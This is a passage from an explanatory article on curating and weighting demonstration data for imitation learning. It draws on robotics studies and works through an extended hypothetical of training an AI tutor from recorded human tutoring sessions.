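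*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), a second study by the same author, shows how unstable such rankings can be. Bedi used a more realistic simulator and again planted early releases, this time in 64 of 80 demonstrations. The policy succeeded 3% of the time without filtering and 63% after smoothness filtering, although results varied by about 31 points between runs. Using the score that best detected the faulty demonstrations led to a policy that succeeded only 13% of the time, while using a weaker detector led to 90%.

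The study's design explains some of the oddity. Each method kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 were sound, so every filtered set contained at least 44 faulty ones. The results therefore depended heavily on which faulty demonstrations remained. The detector that led to 90% also compared each recording with a separate set of good recordings, which a company may not have.

The positive and negative findings on smoothness are mostly consistent because the studies measured different things. RINSE and the power score did well on recordings whose main fault was clumsiness, and RoboMimic's labels reflect who made each recording, which is closely tied to speed. Bedi's planted errors and Bassi's failed attempts are mistakes about what to do, and an arm can make them smoothly. Clumsy movements also tend to cancel out when a policy averages over many recordings, but an error that always occurs at the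 same point doesn't, so it does more harm and is harder to find.

In tutoring, a score based on pauses and false starts might detect a hesitant explanation, which is like a shaky movement. But it would probably rank a fluent explanation of the wrong rule among the company's best sessions, even though that mistake is like dropping an object.

### When a trial takes a year

CUPID and Demo-SCORE can detect such errors, but only if someone can run the policy many times and quickly see how each attempt ended. A robot arm can try to tuck a box 25 times in an afternoon, with each result visible at once, but an AI tutor would have to teach real pupils and wait for their exam results.

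The company would also need far more trials to use exam results than to use an immediate test. If asking a question helps 80% of pupils in an immediate test and giving the answer helps 50%, about 18 trials of each make the difference twice its standard error. If asking instead raises exam results by 0.1 SD, and pupils' results vary for other reasons with an SD of 0.6, the company would need about 290 pupils taught in each way to meet the same standard. By the time their results arrived, it would probably have replaced the policy that taught them, and influence scores describe only the policy that produced the rollouts.

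A quiz after each session would give faster results, but it would carry the dangers of any proxy outcome. The company could also run the AI tutor on simulated pupils, but the scores would then favour whatever works on the simulation. Scores based on the recording alone avoid the wait. However, the evidence for them comes from work with robot arms, so the company should first check whether high-scoring past sessions were followed by better exam results among similar pupils.

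## Turning scores into a training set

A company that has scored its demonstrators or their sessions can drop the low scorers, weight each demonstration based on the scores, or keep everything and give the network each demonstration's score as an input. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats all three as ways to turn a reinforcement learning problem into an imitation problem.

### Drop, weight or label

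Dropping means ordinary cloning on K, the set of recorded actions whose score passes a cut-off:

$$L_{\text{drop}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(s,a)\in K}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Weighting keeps every action but lets some count for more, as confidence labels do:

$$L_{\text{weight}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With labels, every action counts equally, but the network also receives a label z, such as "high" or "low":

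$$L_{\text{label}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i, z_i)$$

Once the policy is trained, the company always sets z to "high".

In the 100 recordings where a pupil gets a fraction wrong, 40 tutors ask a question and 60 give the answer. Suppose 30 of the questions and 15 of the answers come from high-scoring sessions.

| Use of the score | How often the policy asks |
|---|---|
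| None | 40% |
| Drop low scorers | 67% |
| Give low scorers half weight | 48% |
| Label everything and request "high" | 67% |

Dropping the low-scoring recordings gives the same result here as labelling them, because a policy asked for "high" imitates only the high-scoring recordings of this situation. But labelling also lets the network learn from low-scoring sessions how pupils write, what they misunderstand and how they react to an explanation. The network can use this when it acts as a good tutor would.

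### Weighting by advantage

Reinforcement learning researchers often base the weights on advantage, which is how much better an action is than the usual one in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q is the average result after taking action a, V is the average result when demonstrators act as they usually do, and the advantage of an action is Q − V. In the fractions example, the demonstrators' usual mix of actions helps 62% of pupils. Asking helps 80%, so its advantage is +0.18, while giving the answer helps 50%, so its advantage is −0.12.

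A common weight is e<sup>A/β</sup>, where a smaller β makes the selection stricter. The policy asks 64% of the time with β = 0.3 and 93% of the time with β = 0.1, but at 0.1 each recording that gives the answer counts only a twentieth as much as one that asks. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) objects that this kind of weighting throws away so much data that it amounts to filtering.

Several recent robotics methods use a simpler relative of advantage, the progress a model thinks the robot made during a short stretch of the recording. *SARM* (2025) replaced the equal weights of ordinary cloning with weights of this kind. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calculates them as

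$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_t-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where r<sub>t</sub> is the predicted progress, and μ and σ are its mean and SD across the data. A stretch with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two SDs below average gets zero. *Grana* (2026) uses just three weights, 1, 0.5 and 0, so an action that loses a little ground still counts for half.

These methods work on short stretches because a single recording often contains both good and bad parts. *WARP-RM* (2026) points out that dropping whole episodes loses the good parts of poor recordings and keeps the fumbles in good ones. The reported gains are fairly consistent. In *TOPReward* (2026), weighted cloning beat plain cloning on all six real robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dropped low-quality stretches instead, and success across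 several tasks rose from 35.0% to 42.5%.

Visible progress would be a risky guide in tutoring, because a diagnostic question may produce none for several minutes, while giving the answer completes the exercise at once. The company would need a model that predicts the exam result from the session so far, trained on past sessions with known results.

### Labels in robot policies

Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, label actions by advantage instead of weighting them. They train one network to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. If the prediction falls from 400 to 330 during 50 steps, the robot has progressed 20 steps more than usual, so the advantage is +20. They then add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the training data, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. They always label human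 corrections positive.

Amin and colleagues trained two laundry-folding policies on the same data, one with labels and the other with advantage weights. The weighted policy had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, and the labelled one folded far more items per hour.

A later model from the same company, *π0.7*, uses labels that are easier for a person to check. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labeled each episode with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark wherever the robot made a mistake. When they run the robot, they ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest in the data. Labeling the data this way lets them train on failures and on attempts by earlier models.

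They also tested whether labels change how much data is worth keeping. They ranked laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Models trained with labels kept improving as weaker recordings were added, while models trained without labels could get worse.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared dropping bad moments with labelling them, using the same classifier for both. A robot had to open a wardrobe door, and the classifier flagged 5.7% of the recorded moments as bad. Plain cloning on all the recordings succeeded in 34% of trials, compared with 76% when the flagged moments were dropped and 86% when they were labelled. With 50 trials each, the gap between dropping and labelling could be chance, but the gap between plain cloning and dropping is far too large for that.

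A label can also have little effect on a network's output. Wang and colleagues' robot stacked bowls successfully in 70% of trials when they wrote the label into its instructions, and in 90% when they fed the same label directly into the part of the network that produces movements.

Labels don't correct a bad score. The robot labels mostly describe what happened in the recording, whereas a tutor's exam results also reflect luck and the pupils' abilities. If the company used one year of results to label 20 people "top tutor", a policy given that label would imitate tutors with an average true effect of 0.18, the same as if the company had dropped everyone else.

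### What keeping twenty tutors costs

Keeping the top 20 of 200 tutors gives that gain of 0.18 but discards 90% of the recordings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much data the policy needs. Suppose the policy falls short of the tutors it copies by c/√N, where N is the number of pupils in the recordings. The table uses invented values of c to compare a skill that is easy to copy (c = 1) with one that takes much more data (c = 6).

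| Tutors kept | Pupils recorded | Tutors' average true effect | Policy's effect, c = 1 | Policy's effect, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Strict selection is best for the easily copied skill. For the harder one, keeping 20 tutors is no better than keeping everyone, and the best number to keep is between 40 and 100. Strict selection can also work for robots. Agia and colleagues trained some of the best policies on RoboMimic's tasks with less than a third of the recordings.

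The number of recordings also doesn't show which pupils they cover. Suppose ten specialists teach all the pupils who arrive two years behind, and they are as skilled as the other tutors on average. Even if the scores are perfectly fair, there is a 34% chance that none of the ten is in the top 20. The AI tutor would then have no examples of teaching these pupils. Labels wouldn't fully solve this, because no training example would pair "top tutor" with a struggling pupil, and the network would have to extrapolate to that combination.

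Ai and colleagues showed that coverage matters separately from quantity. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on tasks that weren't in its training data.

One remedy is to select tutors separately for each group of pupils instead of across the whole company. The company could keep the best tenth of the tutors who teach struggling pupils and the best tenth of those who teach the rest. But smaller groups make each comparison noisier, and in a group of ten specialists the best tenth is only one tutor.

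### When weights are safer than a cut-off

A cut-off after the top 20 tutors includes the 20th and excludes the 21st, though one year of results isn't enough to distinguish them. Weights based on shrunken estimates avoid this jump. Suppose each tutor's weight is proportional to how far their shrunken estimate is above average, and anyone below average gets zero weight. About 100 tutors then have some influence, and their weighted average true effect is 0.13.

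Unequal weights act like a smaller sample. A standard measure of its size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is about 64 tutors here. A cut-off with the same average effect of 0.13 would keep only 52. The gain in sample size is modest, but the gain in coverage is larger. The chance of losing all ten specialists is about 5% with the cut-off and less than 0.1% with the weights.

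A cut-off at a raw score of +0.40 would also keep the earlier tutor who scored +0.50 with 5 pupils and drop the one who scored +0.30 with 75. Their shrunken estimates were 0.12 and 0.25, so weighting by those estimates counts each of the second tutor's sessions about twice as much as each of the first's.

A cut-off is still better for sessions with a known serious error. If a tutor taught a false rule about fractions, giving that session a weight of 0.2 would still teach the AI the rule, only more weakly. A cut-off is also simpler when results are reliable, recordings are plentiful and every demonstrator handles the same kinds of cases.

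### When everyone together beats the best

A policy can sometimes outperform all of its demonstrators, as Zhang and colleagues found with two of their three chess models. Selecting demonstrators, however, relies on the assumption that better demonstrators make a better policy.

Those models did so only when they favoured their likeliest moves. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly a policy does this:

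$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}$$

At τ = 1, the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrators did. As τ approaches zero, it always takes the most likely action. Suppose there are four possible replies to a pupil, and tutors choose the best one 40% of the time. Their mistakes may be spread evenly over the other three, or one wrong reply may make up 45% of all replies.

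| Temperature | Policy chooses best reply, mistakes spread evenly | Policy chooses best reply, one common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When mistakes differ, a low temperature removes them. When most people make the same one, it turns a frequent mistake into a constant one.

In the chess experiments, the benefit of a lower temperature came from a small number of positions. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program, by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder. They blunder at different moments, so most of them would have avoided any particular blunder.

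Zhang and colleagues think their third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass those players because their moves were less varied. In positions that came up often, the recorded moves did become more alike as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may be something like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player's remaining mistakes more often come from gaps in understanding that others at that level share.

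For actions measured on a scale, such as how hard to make the next exercise, there is a formula for what survives. If each of N people has an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Suppose a typical tutor misjudges the right difficulty by one school year, and the best tutor by half a year. If the tutors' errors are independent, the average of 200 tutors is off by only 0.07 years, so imitating everyone is much better than imitating the best tutor. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by 0.55 years, and imitating the best tutor is slightly better. Recruiting more tutors wouldn't help, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

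### People who record mostly what they do well

Shared mistakes needn't be fatal if people mostly record work they are good at. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two demonstrators, a and b, they prove that a policy can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

where r<sub>x</sub> is how well a person does on case x, and g is the share of the recordings of that case that come from that person. In other words, whoever is better at a kind of case must tend to supply more of its recordings.

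Suppose one tutor succeeds with 90% of fractions lessons and 50% of geometry lessons, and another has the opposite strengths. Each succeeds 70% of the time on an even mix of the two topics. If both teach the two topics equally often, a policy cloned from them also succeeds 70% of the time. If each instead supplies 80% of the recordings in their own speciality, the policy succeeds 82% of the time at the same temperature.

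Abreu and colleagues simulated many experts who each knew only 1% of a set of facts. A language model trained on their writing became almost perfectly accurate when the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. On questions that no single expert could answer, because they required one fact from each of two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step.

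This conflicts with random assignment. Giving every tutor the same mix of topics makes comparisons fair, but it means many recordings show tutors teaching their weak topics. The company could randomly assign pupils to find out which topics each tutor teaches well, then let tutors specialise when it records most of its training data. Alternatively, it could give each tutor a separate weight for each topic.

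### Learning the weights, or improving the demonstrators

All of these rules fix the weights before training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, instead learn the weights and the policy together with a method called CAIL. In general form, such methods solve

$$\min_w\; L_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

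The inner problem is weighted cloning, where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on demonstration i. The outer loss measures how well the resulting policy performs, and training raises the weight of demonstrations that reduce this loss. In simulated and real robot tasks, CAIL outperformed earlier methods and learned a successful policy even when none of the demonstrations was optimal.

The method is weak for tutoring because its outer loss requires a lot of outcome data. A company with 5,000 sessions could fit 5,000 weights to the exam results of a few hundred pupils, and many of the weights would reflect luck. Learning one weight per tutor or teaching method would reduce this overfitting.

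The company can also try to improve the recordings as it makes them. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who steer a humanoid robot. After each episode, an AI model estimates from the video how far the task progressed, and a program measures jerky movement, stalling, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and movement close to the robot's limits. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when, and what to change next time.

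In a pilot with three novices and two tasks, the novice who received this feedback improved faster than the other two. That novice may have been a quicker learner, so the pilot shows little more than that the system is usable. But the possible benefit is large. If feedback raised every tutor's effect by 0.08, the company would gain as much as by dropping the worse half of its tutors, and it would keep all its recordings. The feedback has to be right, though, because 200 tutors who follow the same bad advice will all make the same mistake.

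### Testing a rule on new tutors and new pupils

A selection rule will usually look good on the data used to develop it. To test it on other people, the company can divide its 200 tutors into five groups of 40, develop the rule on four groups, and apply it to the fifth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. All of a tutor's sessions must stay in one group, because otherwise the rule may be fit to individual tutors and still appear to work on new ones.

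The test also needs new cases. If the rule uses this year's exam results, the company should judge it by next year's, because the same lucky exam could otherwise raise both the score and the test result. It can then compare next year's results for pupils whose tutors the rule would keep with those for pupils whose tutors it would drop.

With half the tutors in each group, the difference between the groups' average results would have a standard error of about 0.03. A rule based on one year of exam results should produce a difference of about 0.17, which the test would easily detect. Ratings that have a 0.28 correlation with true effects should produce a difference of about 0.07, just over twice the standard error. With only 60 tutors, the standard error would roughly double, and the test would probably miss the smaller difference.

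Passing this test shows that the rule finds better tutors, but not that it produces a better AI tutor. To test that, the company has to train at least three policies: one on the selected recordings, one on a random selection of the same size and one on everything. If the first policy beats the second, the score is informative, and if it also beats the third, discarding the other recordings was worthwhile. The company should look separately at results for pupils who arrived behind, because a rule that removed the specialists could still improve the overall average.

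Wang and colleagues' robot study is a good example of using separate data for each step. They used 400 recordings to train their classifier, another 200 to train policies and another 250 to check the classifier's labels. They also reported the uncertainty in each result. Their best policy stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from 74% to 97%.

The company should choose one rule before it looks at the test results. If it tried ten useless rules, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.
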